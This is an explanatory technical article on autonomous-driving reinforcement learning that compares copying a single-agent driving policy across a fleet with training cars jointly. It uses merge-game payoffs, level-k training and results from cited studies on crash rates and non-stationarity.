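# Reusing one learned driving policy across many cars versus training the cars together

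## The two strategies and the terms they need

A driving policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what a car observes into an action such as braking or changing lanes. Developers can train one car among vehicles that do not learn and then copy its policy into any number of cars, or they can train many cars at the same time on the same road. Either strategy can end with one network installed in a whole fleet, so the question is how much the choice between them matters.

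Car A is on a ramp that joins the right-hand lane of a highway, and its lane is about to end. Car B is in the right-hand lane, slightly behind A, and the only gap A can reach is the one in front of B. A can merge easily if B slows a little, but if B holds its speed, A has to brake hard or squeeze in.

Under single-agent training, only A learns. B follows a fixed program, such as one that brakes smoothly whenever a car appears in front. Over thousands of attempts, A learns how boldly it can enter a gap with that kind of driver behind it. Policy reuse then copies A's network into B and all the other cars without further training, so B no longer runs the program that A practiced against.

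Under joint training, A and B both learn from the start. A learns how B responds to a push, while B learns what ramp cars do when it leaves them room. What either has learned can become outdated as the other changes. In *Transfer Learning versus Multi-agent Learning regarding Distributed Decision-Making in Highway Traffic*, Schutera, Goby and colleagues (2018) tried both strategies in one simulated highway. They call policy reuse "transfer learning", as do some other papers.

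### How one car learns

In reinforcement learning, a car learns by trial and error. At each time step it receives an observation, picks an action and gets a reward, a number the designer assigns to what just happened. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning-based Control in a Yield-sign Controlled Intersection* (Gujgiczer and Szabó, 2026) describes a typical set-up. The observation lists the position, speed and heading of the car and its nearest neighbors. The actions are "slower", "idle" and "faster". The basic reward adds one point for arriving, adds a bonus for driving at 7 to 9 meters per second, and subtracts five points for a collision.

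Training does not aim at the next reward but at the return, the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, the value Schutera and colleagues used, a reward ten steps later counts for about 35% of an immediate one. This matters at a merge, where braking slows the car immediately but its benefit comes only some seconds later. The learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

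The reward also does much to determine how considerately a car drives. Gujgiczer and Szabó note that an agent trained alone can also learn selfless behavior if the reward encourages it. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024) complain that most work takes the viewpoint of the individual vehicle and so produces self-centered, possibly aggressive driving. This is a fair criticism of common practice, but not of single-agent training in general.

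Most of the driving experiments use one of two learning algorithms. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained to estimate the return that would follow each available action. The car usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one so that it keeps trying alternatives. The algorithm stores past experience and trains on random samples of it, so that the most recent stretch of road does not dominate training.

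*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization, or PPO. The network outputs action probabilities directly, and the algorithm alternates between collecting experience and raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Because large changes can ruin a working policy, a clipping rule removes the incentive to move a probability more than a set amount, typically 20%, from its old value in one round.

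### The other drivers are part of the environment

The standard mathematical model for a single learner is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a reward function, and a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Littman pointed out in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* that this model assumes the environment's rules never change, so any other agent must be treated as part of the environment, with behavior that never adapts.

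Littman's alternative is the Markov game, in which each of $n$ agents has its own actions and reward function, and the next state depends on the actions of all the agents. This is the natural description of traffic, except that a real car's policy works from a partial observation, limited to what its sensors detect, rather than the full state. The formulas below use the full state to make them easier to read.

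What does a Markov game look like from inside one car? Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, work this out. Write $a_i$ for the action of car $i$, $a_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone else, and $\pi_j(a_j \mid s)$ for the probability that driver $j$ picks action $a_j$ in state $s$. Car $i$ then faces this effective environment:

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

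The sum runs over every combination of actions the other drivers might take. Each term is the chance that $s'$ follows from that combination, weighted by how likely the other drivers are to choose it. The $P$ on the right describes the physics of the road, and the $\pi_j$ are the other drivers' policies, which car $i$ experiences as part of its environment.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter in the merge. If A's push into the gap succeeds 99% of the time when B eases off and 60% of the time when B holds its speed, and B's program eases off in 95% of such situations, A's chance of success is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 97%. If B instead runs a policy that eases off only 30% of the time, the same push on the same road succeeds about 72% of the time. A's network cannot detect this change in advance, so A keeps pushing into the gap.

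A policy that earns the highest return against one fixed set of $\pi_j$ is a best response to those drivers, but it may not be a good response to others. Policy reuse replaces the $\pi_j$ all at once after training. Joint training keeps changing them during training, a difficulty called non-stationarity.

### One network or several, alone or in company

People often treat two design choices as one: whether the cars share a network, and whether that network learned alone or among other learners.

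Parameter sharing means only that all the cars use one set of network weights, with each car feeding the network its own observations. The cars can still act differently at the same moment because their observations differ. If A's lane is ending and B has a car alongside, the network can output a different action for each. When the cars also learn together, every car's experience updates the same weights. In a small foraging game that Albrecht and colleagues ran, sharing reduced the number of steps needed to learn but left the final score about the same. They also warn that sharing suits agents whose best policies are identical. If two robots that see the same thing must go to different places, a shared policy cannot send them there unless each robot's observation includes a label unique to it, and even that may not be enough in practice.

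| Strategy | Who learns | Other traffic during training | What drives the cars afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy reuse | One car | Scripted or replayed | One network, copied into every car |
| Self-play | Many or all cars, through one network | Mostly or only cars running that same network | One network in every car |
| Joint training without sharing | Several cars, each with its own network | Other learners, sometimes scripted cars as well | A different network in each car |

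Policy reuse and self-play both end with every car running a copy of the same network, so only the training history distinguishes the two fleets. The term "parameter sharing" does not show how a network was trained, because it applies to both strategies. Schutera and colleagues use it for their transfer strategy, which is accurate because the copies share weights.

The experiment also varied the reward along with whether the cars trained together. The car that trained alone was rewarded for its own average speed, while the cars that trained together were rewarded for the group's average speed. A group reward introduces the problem of credit assignment, which is working out how much each car contributed to the reward.

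Littman's paper gives an early and fairly clean example of changing only the opponent a player trains against. Two players compete for a ball on a four-by-five grid. Littman trained one player by Q-learning, the ancestor of DQN, against an opponent that moved at random, and another by the same algorithm against a second learner. The two learners had separate value tables, so they did not share a policy. Both trained players won over 99% of their games against the random opponent. Against a hand-written opponent that neither had met, the player trained against random moves won 26% of its games and the player trained against a learner won 76%.

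That gap is limited evidence. Littman attributed it partly to luck, because the second player had happened to learn a defense that suited this particular opponent, and thought a slightly different one would have reversed the result. When Littman then trained new challengers to beat each player, neither original player won a game. Soccer is also purely competitive, while merging is not. Still, training the same algorithm against different opponents produced players that behaved very differently against an unfamiliar opponent, and their scores against their training opponents did not reveal this difference.

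### Scripted and replayed traffic

In single-agent training, something has to drive the other cars. The crudest method is to have them pick their actions at random, as the cars without a learned policy do in DeepTraffic, the browser-based highway simulation that Schutera and colleagues used. Gujgiczer and Szabó observe that researchers more often use two models from traffic science, one for following the car ahead and one for changing lanes.

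The Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, handles following. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams recorded on German freeways. It takes a car's speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car ahead and the closing speed $\Delta v$, and returns an acceleration:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

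Here $a$ is the maximum acceleration, $b$ a comfortable braking rate, $v_0$ the desired speed, $s_0$ the gap in standing traffic and $T$ the time headway to the car ahead. On an empty road the last term in the bracket vanishes and the car speeds up towards $v_0$. When the actual gap $s$ falls below the desired gap $s^*$, that term exceeds 1 and the car brakes. With a standing gap of 2 meters and a headway of 1.5 seconds, a car moving at 10 meters per second in a dense queue keeps a gap of about 17 meters. Closing in on a slower car increases $s^*$, so braking starts early, which is why Treiber and colleagues describe the model as accident-free.

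The only other car in the equation is the one in front. A plain IDM driver in B's place doesn't make room for a car waiting on the ramp, and brakes once that car has moved in ahead.

MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes", decides when to change lane. It applies two tests. The move must not force the new follower to brake harder than a set limit, typically 4 m/s². It must also be worth making, a condition that *Automating Traffic Model Enhancement with AI Research Agent* (2024) writes as

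$$\tilde a_c - a_c + p\,(\tilde a_n - a_n + \tilde a_o - a_o) > \Delta a_{th}$$

The letters $c$, $n$ and $o$ stand for the car itself, its new follower and its old follower, and the tilde marks the acceleration each would have after the change. The politeness factor $p$ sets how much weight the followers get. Suppose a lane change would raise the car's acceleration by 0.8 m/s², lower the new follower's by 1.2 and raise the old follower's by 0.1, with a threshold of 0.2. At $p = 0.5$ the left side is 0.25 and the car changes lanes, but at $p = 1$ it is −0.3 and the car stays in its lane. Raising $p$ therefore makes all the scripted traffic more considerate, and a car that trains in that traffic adapts to whichever value the researcher chose.

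That number is often a convention. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) uses the standard MOBIL values from the literature because lane changes were too rare in its highway traffic recordings to fit the values reliably.

Replayed human logs are the other common stand-in. The simulator moves each recorded car along the path it took when a human drove it. The speeds and hesitations are real, but a replayed car cannot react. If A merges a second earlier than the car in the recording did, B still follows its recorded path, even if that takes it through A. Waymax and Nocturne, two simulators in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, can replay traffic this way.

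Scripted, replayed and learning cars differ in their policy $\pi_j$ in the effective-environment formula. A scripted car responds to the state by a fixed rule. A replayed car's action depends only on the time. A learning car also responds to the state, but its rule changes during training.

### Traffic density and the share of learned cars

"More self-driving cars on the road" can mean a higher share of learned cars, with or without higher traffic density. The share of learned cars is the fraction of all vehicles that run a learned policy. Traffic density is the number of vehicles per length of road, including human-driven ones. Treiber and colleagues count it per kilometer and lane. If a city replaces human-driven taxis with automated ones, the share rises and the density stays the same. If a company adds automated taxis to the existing traffic, both rise.

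Schutera and colleagues varied the share of learned cars at constant density in DeepTraffic, a simulation that always contains 20 cars. They raised the number of learned cars from 1 to 11, and so the share from 5% to 55%. Density can also change on its own. If a kilometer of single-lane road holds 20 cars and then 40, with half of them learned each time, the share stays at 50%. But with cars 5 meters long, the average gap shrinks from 45 meters to 20, which makes merging a different task.

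Density and the share of learned cars affect a learning car differently. Density determines how much room there is and how often cars get in each other's way, while the share determines which policies appear in the product over $\pi_j$. An experiment that changes both at once cannot show which one caused a difference, and it is easy to change both. In Gujgiczer and Szabó's basic set-ups, the car that trained alone shared the intersection with ten scripted cars at the start, and more arrived during the episode. Their joint training used four cars, all learners. The number of cars at the start therefore fell from eleven to four, while the share of learned cars rose from 9% to 100%.

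## What happens when a policy trained alone meets copies of itself

Let $J(\pi, \sigma)$ be the return one car can expect when it runs policy $\pi$ and all the other cars run $\sigma$. If the scripted drivers follow $\sigma_0$, single-agent training searches for the best response to them:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \sigma_0)$$

After policy reuse, each car earns $J(\pi^*, \pi^*)$ instead, a quantity that training never estimated. For $\pi^*$ to still be the best choice, a different condition has to hold:

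$$J(\pi^*, \pi^*) \geq J(\pi, \pi^*) \quad \text{for every } \pi$$

When all the cars run a policy that is a best response to itself, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no car could do better by changing its policy alone. Single-agent training doesn't push a policy toward this condition. If a policy comes close to meeting it, that is because of the scripted drivers and the task.

The condition concerns what a car could gain by driving differently, which isn't quite the same as safety. For example, two cars that always yield to each other will avoid a collision without ever merging, and either car would gain if it went while the other yielded.

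### A merge game with numbers

Suppose cars A and B reach the same gap and must decide simultaneously whether to go or yield. The payoffs below are invented and show A's side; B's are symmetric.

| | B yields | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | 1 | −5 |
| **A yields** | 0 | 0.5 |

If one car yields and the other goes, the one that yields still earns 0.5, because it can follow once the gap clears. If both yield, neither car moves.

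Suppose the scripted drivers yield 95% of the time. Going then earns the learner 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−5) = 0.70 on average, while yielding earns 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The learner therefore goes every time, which is the best choice against these drivers. But when both cars use this policy, both go and each gets −5.

Going stops being the best response once about 11% of the cars the policy meets are copies of itself. If a fraction $c$ of those cars are copies, going earns $0.70 - 5.7c$ and yielding earns $0.025 + 0.475c$, and the two are equal at $c \approx 0.11$. At that point, going earns about 0.08, down from 0.70 with no copies.

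The 11% threshold depends heavily on the penalty for a crash. It would be 37% if the penalty were −1 instead of −5, and about 1% if it were −15, so that figure can't be assumed to hold on a real road. The game also leaves out time. A real merge lasts several seconds, and a car that detects the other failing to yield can often still brake.

### What joint training can and cannot repair

If A and B learn together, both receive the −5, and neither can learn to go every time. How much better they do depends on what the network can observe.

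The hardest case is one in which the cars share a network and their observations are identical. All the network can choose is a probability $p$ of going, the same for both cars, and each car then expects

$$1.5\,p(1-p) - 5p^2$$

This peaks at about 0.087 per car, when $p \approx 0.115$. More training can't improve on that, since it is the maximum over all rules that treat the two cars alike. At this $p$, both cars yield in 78% of encounters and nothing happens.

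Cars that each learn from their own payoff wouldn't keep going only 11.5% of the time. Against a car that does, going earns 0.31 and yielding earns 0.06, so each car has a reason to go more often. The only random rule that is a best response to itself is to go 15.4% of the time. When both cars follow it, each earns 0.077, slightly less than when both go 11.5% of the time.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) proved in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* that when all players receive the same reward, a rule that is locally the best among shared rules is also a Nash equilibrium. The 11.5% rule is therefore stable if both cars receive the sum of their payoffs, but it is still a poor rule. A taxi example in the same paper shows why stability is not enough. Two identical self-driving taxis have to serve two groups of passengers, one going home and one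 going to work. The taxis earn 2 if they split up and 1 if they choose the same group. The best shared rule is to toss a coin, which averages 1.5, and neither taxi can improve on that by changing its own rule alone.

If both cars can see who has priority, for instance from the road markings, the policy "go with priority, yield without it" gives one car 1 and the other 0.5, an average of 0.75. The policy is also a best response to itself, because the car with priority would get 0 instead of 1 if it yielded, and the other would get −5 instead of 0.5 if it went. The cars must agree on who has priority, however. If each misjudges it 5% of the time, independently of the other, the average drops to 0.44.

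Single-agent training can find this rule as well. Suppose the scripted drivers respect priority 95% of the time, whichever car has it. The learner's best response is to go when it has priority and yield when it doesn't, and copies of it earn 0.75 when they meet. That is far more than the 0.087 earned by copies of a jointly trained policy that can't see priority, so in this game what the policy observes matters more than how it was trained.

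An observation, such as a signal showing who has priority, helps only if the training traffic gave the learner a reason to use it. If the scripted drivers yield 95% of the time regardless of priority, the learner learns to go whether or not it has priority, and its copies crash even though they can see the signal.

Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, built such signals into a jointly trained policy. Nine cars shared one network in a forced merge, with one car on the ramp and eight in the target lane. Each car's observation included a flag for its lane and an index identifying it within the group. The index is easy to supply in a simulation with nine fixed players, but two cars on an open road would need something they can both see, such as which of them is ahead.

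Joint training also has a reuse problem, because it fits each policy to the partners it happened to train with. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of separate networks together to play laser tag on a grid. They then paired players from different training runs, which differed only in their random seed. Average reward fell by 34% on the smallest map and by 72% on the largest. Laser tag is very different from driving, and a fleet trained by self-play avoids this problem as long as its cars meet only copies of themselves. But training policies together clearly doesn't guarantee that they will cope with unfamiliar partners.

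### When reuse should work

Reuse should work when the cars barely affect each other, because $J(\pi, \sigma)$ then hardly depends on the other cars' policy $\sigma$. Lanctot and colleagues repeated the partner swap in two games that needed little coordination, collecting apples and walking to a destination. The losses were 0.3% and 2.2%.

O'Keeffe, Santi and colleagues (2019), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Minimize Taxi Idle Times*, computed the best way for a single taxi to look for passengers with no other taxis around, then gave that policy to a population of taxis. They used the street networks of Manhattan, San Francisco and Singapore, plus a small artificial grid. With few taxis, the copies spent little time idle. As the number of taxis grew, performance got worse, and on the crowded grid the copies did worse than taxis driving at random. In Singapore, however, the copies beat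 the alternatives at every density.

O'Keeffe and colleagues then put one new learning taxi among the copies, with two taxis per intersection. The new taxi beat the copies on all four networks, on three of them by working a few intersections that looked less promising and that the copies neglected. Anyone who plans to reuse a policy could run the same test. If a new learner can clearly beat the copies, the policy is not a best response to itself.

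Traffic density affects how often copies meet, even at a fixed share of learned cars. If 10% of cars are copies and a merging car has two neighbors that matter, the chance that at least one is a copy is 19%. With six such neighbors, it is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. These figures assume that copies are spread evenly through traffic, but real fleets are spread unevenly. In 2024, the robotaxi company Waymo had programmed its cars to honk when another car reversed too close to them. Waymo told CBS News that the feature worked well in the city, but that it hadn't expected so much honking in its own parking lots, where the cars kept backing toward each other. The cars were following an engineered rule rather than a learned policy, but the example shows that the average share of copies in a city can't be used to estimate their share in a particular place.

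It also helps if the scripted drivers behave as the copies will. A simulator with lifelike human drivers prepares a car for people, but the copies may drive quite differently. In the merge game, each percentage point by which the copies yield less often than the scripted drivers takes 0.06 off the payoff for going, so a small mismatch does little harm.

In one of Yan and Liu's experiments, a car trained alone among IDM drivers had no collisions in 500 merges when tested among jointly trained cars. Its ride was rough, with an average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of 11.2 m/s³, against 0.25 for the jointly trained policy in the same traffic. Among the IDM drivers, it averaged 9.7 meters per second and the jointly trained policy 5.7, which is roughly what the best-response account would predict. The surrounding cars were never copies of the policy trained alone, so this did not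 test reuse.

Another condition is that cars can see who has priority and that the training traffic respects it. The last condition is a variety of drivers in training. A learner that meets both patient and pushy drivers can't assume that the other car will yield, so it has to watch what that car does. Even then, if the policy learns to wait until the other car commits, two copies may wait for each other.

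### Copying, retraining and repeating

Developers can take a middle course between copying a policy once and training all the cars together. They train one car, copy its policy into the traffic, train one new learner in that traffic, and repeat. Only one policy changes at a time, so each round is an ordinary single-agent problem.

Zhong and Hattori (2021), in *Generation of Traffic Flows in Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation with Agent Behaviour Model*, trained a driving policy in two rounds. In the first, one learner drove among 50 rule-based cars. Its collision rate fell below 1%, and it averaged more than 13 meters per second against a target of 16. They then copied its policy into 30 of the other cars, left 20 on the old rules and continued training one learner at a very low learning rate. This raised the share of cars using a learned policy from 2% to 61% without changing the total number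 of cars.

The learner's average speed fell in the second round, which Zhong and Hattori attribute to spacing. The rule-based cars drove bumper to bumper, while the copies kept their distance and so filled up the road. The learner also picked up new skills, such as crawling in a queue and cutting into a line. Zhong and Hattori don't give a collision rate for the second round, and they didn't test the first policy among its copies without retraining. The experiment therefore shows that copies change the traffic, but not how much the retraining helped.

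Behavioral game theory calls this kind of hierarchy level-$k$ reasoning. A level-0 driver follows a fixed rule, a level-1 driver responds optimally to level-0 drivers, and a level-$k$ driver responds optimally to level-$(k-1)$ drivers. Policy reuse puts many level-1 cars on the same road, even though their policy was trained for level-0 traffic.

Researchers mostly use the ladder as a model of people, who seem to think only a few steps ahead. Albaba and Yıldız (2020), in *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory*, found that such policies could model up to 77% of the driver policies in one set of US highway recordings and 72% in another. More recently, *CHARMS* (2025) fixes a level-0 driver and computes the higher levels from it, and *ReWAM* (2026) uses a finite ladder because solving for all the drivers at once would take too long for real-time driving.

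In *Act to Reason*, Köprülü and Yıldız (2021) ran the most direct test of a policy driving among copies of itself. They simulated a merge with a main lane, a ramp and 4 to 28 cars. They used DQN to train policies at levels 1 to 3, each in traffic made up of the level below, then ran each policy for 1,050 episodes in several kinds of traffic. The table gives the share of runs in which the tested car crashed.

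| Policy | In the traffic it trained for | Among its own copies | In a mix of levels 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1.5% | 20.7% | 37.1% |
| Level 2 | 2.3% | 6.9% | 3.9% |
| Level 3 | 2.8% | 4.7% | 6.1% |

The level-1 policy, produced by single-agent training, crashed about 14 times as often among its copies as among scripted drivers. If anything, this understates the problem, because Köprülü and Yıldız ran the last five saved versions of each policy against themselves and kept the one with the fewest accidents. Each car could observe whether it was on the ramp or the main lane, so the policy did not fail because it was unable to tell the cars apart.

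However, the crashes don't closely match the merge game. In mixed traffic, about 90% of the level-1 policy's crashes were into the car ahead, and about 10% happened while merging into another car. The failures came mostly from how the policy followed other cars, which had been safe enough behind rule-based drivers.

The gap between the first two columns shrinks with each level, which suggests the ladder was approaching a policy that suits its own copies. This isn't guaranteed to happen. In the merge game, level 1 always goes. The best response to a car that always goes is to yield, so level 2 always yields, level 3 always goes, and the ladder alternates forever. Two copies of an odd level crash, and two copies of an even level wait for each other.

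Yan and Liu point to a class of games, called potential games, in which repeated best responses are guaranteed to reach an equilibrium if players change their policies one at a time. In these games, a single function tracks what any one player gains by changing its policy alone. The merge game is a potential game, and if A goes and B then responds, B yields and they reach an equilibrium. The ladder never settles because it copies each new policy into both cars, which changes both at once.

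One remedy is to train each new level against a mixture of all the levels below it. In the merge game, levels 2 to 6 then yield, level 7 goes, and in the long run about 15% of the levels go. That share matches the probability of going under the random rule that is a best response to itself, which is an equilibrium. But only the whole collection of policies reproduces this equilibrium, so a fleet that installs just the newest policy does not reproduce it.

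*Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2020) used mixtures of this kind for a car stuck behind a stopped vehicle in a traffic jam, with gaps of 1 to 6 meters. The level-0 drivers combined versions of the IDM and MOBIL, and ranged from never yielding to always yielding. Drivers at odd levels learned to change lanes, while those at higher even levels learned to stay in their lane. Training used 10 to 50 cars. Testing always used 50, with 500 runs for each combination of policy and traffic.

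The level 1, 3 and 5 policies all succeeded more than 90% of the time, whatever the level of the surrounding traffic. Levels 3 and 5 differed little from each other, but both did better than level 1 in higher-level traffic, including traffic with policies they had not encountered in training. Every learned policy still collided in more than 2% of runs. Bouton and colleagues note that the procedure may never converge, but that if it does, it reaches a Nash equilibrium.

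Level 1 performed much better here than in Köprülü and Yıldız's merge, probably in part because Bouton and colleagues left the braking to the IDM. Their network chose only a desired speed and whether to change lanes, so it couldn't learn the following behavior that caused most of the level-1 crashes in the other study. The more varied level-0 drivers may also have helped. This was also an easier test of how a policy handles copies of itself, because the cars in the lane the learner had to enter ran policies for staying in lane rather than copies of its own.

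Köprülü and Yıldız also trained a policy, in mixed traffic, to choose at each moment which of the three levels to imitate. It crashed in 1.5% of runs in mixed traffic and 1.2% among its own copies, so copying it did no measurable harm. Lanctot and colleagues also trained laser tag agents against mixtures of policies. On the largest map, the loss from swapping partners fell from 72% to 25% with three levels and 16% with five, but using ten levels reduced it only to 15%.

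## Why learning together makes the environment unstable

In joint training, all the cars update their policies together, so the behavior of the surrounding traffic keeps changing while each car learns. Retraining in rounds, as Zhong and Hattori did, keeps every other driver's policy fixed while one car learns.

Car $i$'s effective environment combines the physics of the road with the other drivers' policies $\pi_j$. When those drivers learn, the physics stays the same but the $\pi_j$ change, and so do the likely results of car $i$'s actions. In the earlier merge example, A's push into the gap succeeded much less often when B eased off less. If B starts easing off less during training, the same push on the same road fails more often, and A's expected reward falls because a failed push ends in hard braking or a collision.

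This non-stationarity undermines the theory behind Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from each action in each state. After every step it moves the estimate toward a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. A single learner's estimates provably converge to the correct values if the car keeps trying every action, $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate, and taking action $a$ in state $s$ always leads to the same distribution of rewards and next states. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* that other learners break the last condition.

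Learning can still succeed without the guarantee. In 1993, Ming Tan studied independent learners, agents that each run a single-agent algorithm and treat the others as part of the environment. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) notes that this approach has often worked well in practice.

### Two learners that switch together

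In the merge game, suppose A and B both start by yielding, and after each encounter both switch to whichever move would have earned the most against the other's last move. Each finds that going would have earned 1 instead of 0, so next time both go and get −5. Each then finds that yielding would have earned 0.5, so both yield again. The cycle repeats because each car adapts correctly to the other's last move, but the other changes its move at the same time.

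A shared network can cycle in the same way. Suppose it makes each car go with probability $p$. Going then earns $1 - 6p$ on average and yielding earns $0.5p$, so the advantage of going is $1 - 6.5p$. A simple learning rule changes $p$ in proportion to that advantage, keeping it between 0 and 1:

$$p \leftarrow p + \eta\,(1 - 6.5p)$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 1, $p$ jumps from 0 to 1 and back forever. With a step size of 0.1, it moves from 0 to 0.10, 0.135 and 0.147, and settles at about 0.154. Under this rule, $p$ settles for any step size below about 0.31.

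Smaller steps therefore stop the oscillation, but the cars still drive badly. At 0.154, they follow the random rule that earns each car only 0.077.

Two separate networks can do better. If A starts by going 20% of the time and B 10%, A gains by going more often and B by going less often. After three updates with $\eta = 0.1$, B always yields. A soon always goes, and the average payoff is then 0.75. If the starting values were swapped, B would end up going first.

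### Stale experience

A deep Q-network (DQN) trains on stored experience. When the other cars are also learning, many of the stored records show how those cars used to drive, whereas records of scripted cars remain accurate because those cars still drive the same way.

Suppose B used to yield 95% of the time and now yields 80%. Going is now worth −0.2 to A and yielding is worth 0.1, so A should yield. But if four-fifths of A's stored records are from before the change, B yields in 92% of all the records, so going appears to be worth 0.52 and A keeps choosing to go.

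Foerster and colleagues tried two corrections. The first, importance sampling, weights each record by the current probability of the other agents' actions divided by their probability when the agents took them. In the example, an old record in which B yielded gets a weight of 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, and one in which B went gets 0.20/0.05, or 4. The weighted records match B's current behavior, but the estimate is noisy because it depends heavily on a few records with large weights. The second correction adds a "fingerprint" to the network's input, consisting of the training round and the current rate of random exploration, so that the network can distinguish early records from late ones.

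The experiments tested both methods in StarCraft battles with three or five units per side, where a separate agent controlled each unit on the learning side. Fingerprints greatly improved networks that received only current observations, while importance sampling helped them slightly. Networks with a memory of the battle gained less, because they could often infer from their teammates' erratic movements that a record came from early in training. In every case, replaying old data without correction still worked better than training without replay.

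Cars can also share information directly. In *Deep Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Bhalla, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley simulated a highway with at least two learning cars and an aggressive scripted car. Learners that exchanged messages earned higher rewards than independent DQN learners. But on a real road, a car can't rely on getting messages from every other vehicle.

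### Small steps and fresh data

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) avoids most of the stale-data problem because it trains on experience from the current policies and then discards it, but this means it needs fresh experience for every round. Its clipping rule also limits how much each policy changes in a round.

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, introduced independent PPO, in which each agent learns from its own observations, though their agents shared network weights. When they removed clipping, the method performed poorly on all six StarCraft maps used for that test, and lowering the learning rate did not compensate. They suggest that clipping blocks occasional updates that would wreck a policy.

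*Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2022) offers a theoretical explanation by proving a lower bound on how much an agent's return improves in an update. The bound includes a penalty that grows with the sum of all the agents' policy changes, so the more agents there are, the less each one can safely change.

In the merge, suppose A's plan works only if each of ten cars behaves as expected, and each independently does so 95% of the time. The plan then works about 60% of the time. If the rate falls to 90% for every car, the plan works only about 35% of the time, although no single car's behavior has changed much.

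In Sun and colleagues' StarCraft tests, agents improved steadily with a clipping range of 0.1, but their improvement soon stalled with ranges of 0.5 and above, especially with 10 or 27 agents. Very small ranges can make learning too slow to be useful. The proof also assumes that all agents receive the same reward, which drivers on a real road generally don't.

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) give similar advice in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. They recommend a clipping range below 0.2 and, on difficult tasks, at most 10 training passes over each batch of data, whereas tens of passes are common for a single learner. They suspect that extra passes change the agents' policies too much before new data arrives.

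Parameter sharing leaves only one network to train, but each update still changes the traffic because it changes how all the cars drive at once. In the merge game, sharing also prevents the cars from settling on one going and the other yielding, unless their observations differ.

### A critic that sees every car

PPO usually trains two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return, which helps the algorithm measure whether an action turned out better than expected. Only the actor has to run in the car, so during training the critic can use information that no single car will have on the road. Researchers call this centralized training with decentralized execution.

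In 2017 Lowe and colleagues introduced MADDPG, an algorithm whose critic takes the observations and actions of all the agents as input. Jakob Foerster and others proposed a similar critic for StarCraft at about the same time. When the critic's input includes every action, the effective-environment formula no longer contains the other drivers' policies. It reduces to $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, the physics of the road, which learning doesn't change.

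Zhang and colleagues credit MADDPG with prompting much of the later research on controlling large numbers of autonomous vehicles. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), few people still use MADDPG, because newer algorithms such as MAPPO often perform better. MAPPO, the version of PPO that Yu and colleagues studied, still uses a central critic.

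A central critic removes less of the instability than the formula suggests. The return also depends on what every car does later, so the correct estimates still shift as the policies change. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that a central critic should still learn more stably than a decentralized one. But it also proves that, once both have learned accurate values, policy updates from the central critic are at least as noisy as those from the decentralized one, and can be noisier.

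Suppose B goes half the time. If A goes, it earns either 1 or −5, depending on what B does. A critic given only A's observations learns the average, −2. A central critic is also given B's action, so it outputs 1 or −5, but A's policy doesn't have that information when it chooses and must average over the two values. The expected update is the same with either critic.

The central critic therefore doesn't solve the coordination problem. In the Climb Game, an example from the same paper, two agents each pick one of three actions and share the payoff. They get 11 if both pick the first action, −30 if one picks the first and the other the second, and 5 if both pick the third. While the agents still choose at random, the first action averages −6.3 and the third 3.7, so both drift toward the third. Over 50 runs, agents with either kind of critic settled on the payoff of 5, while a single controller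 choosing both actions always found the 11.

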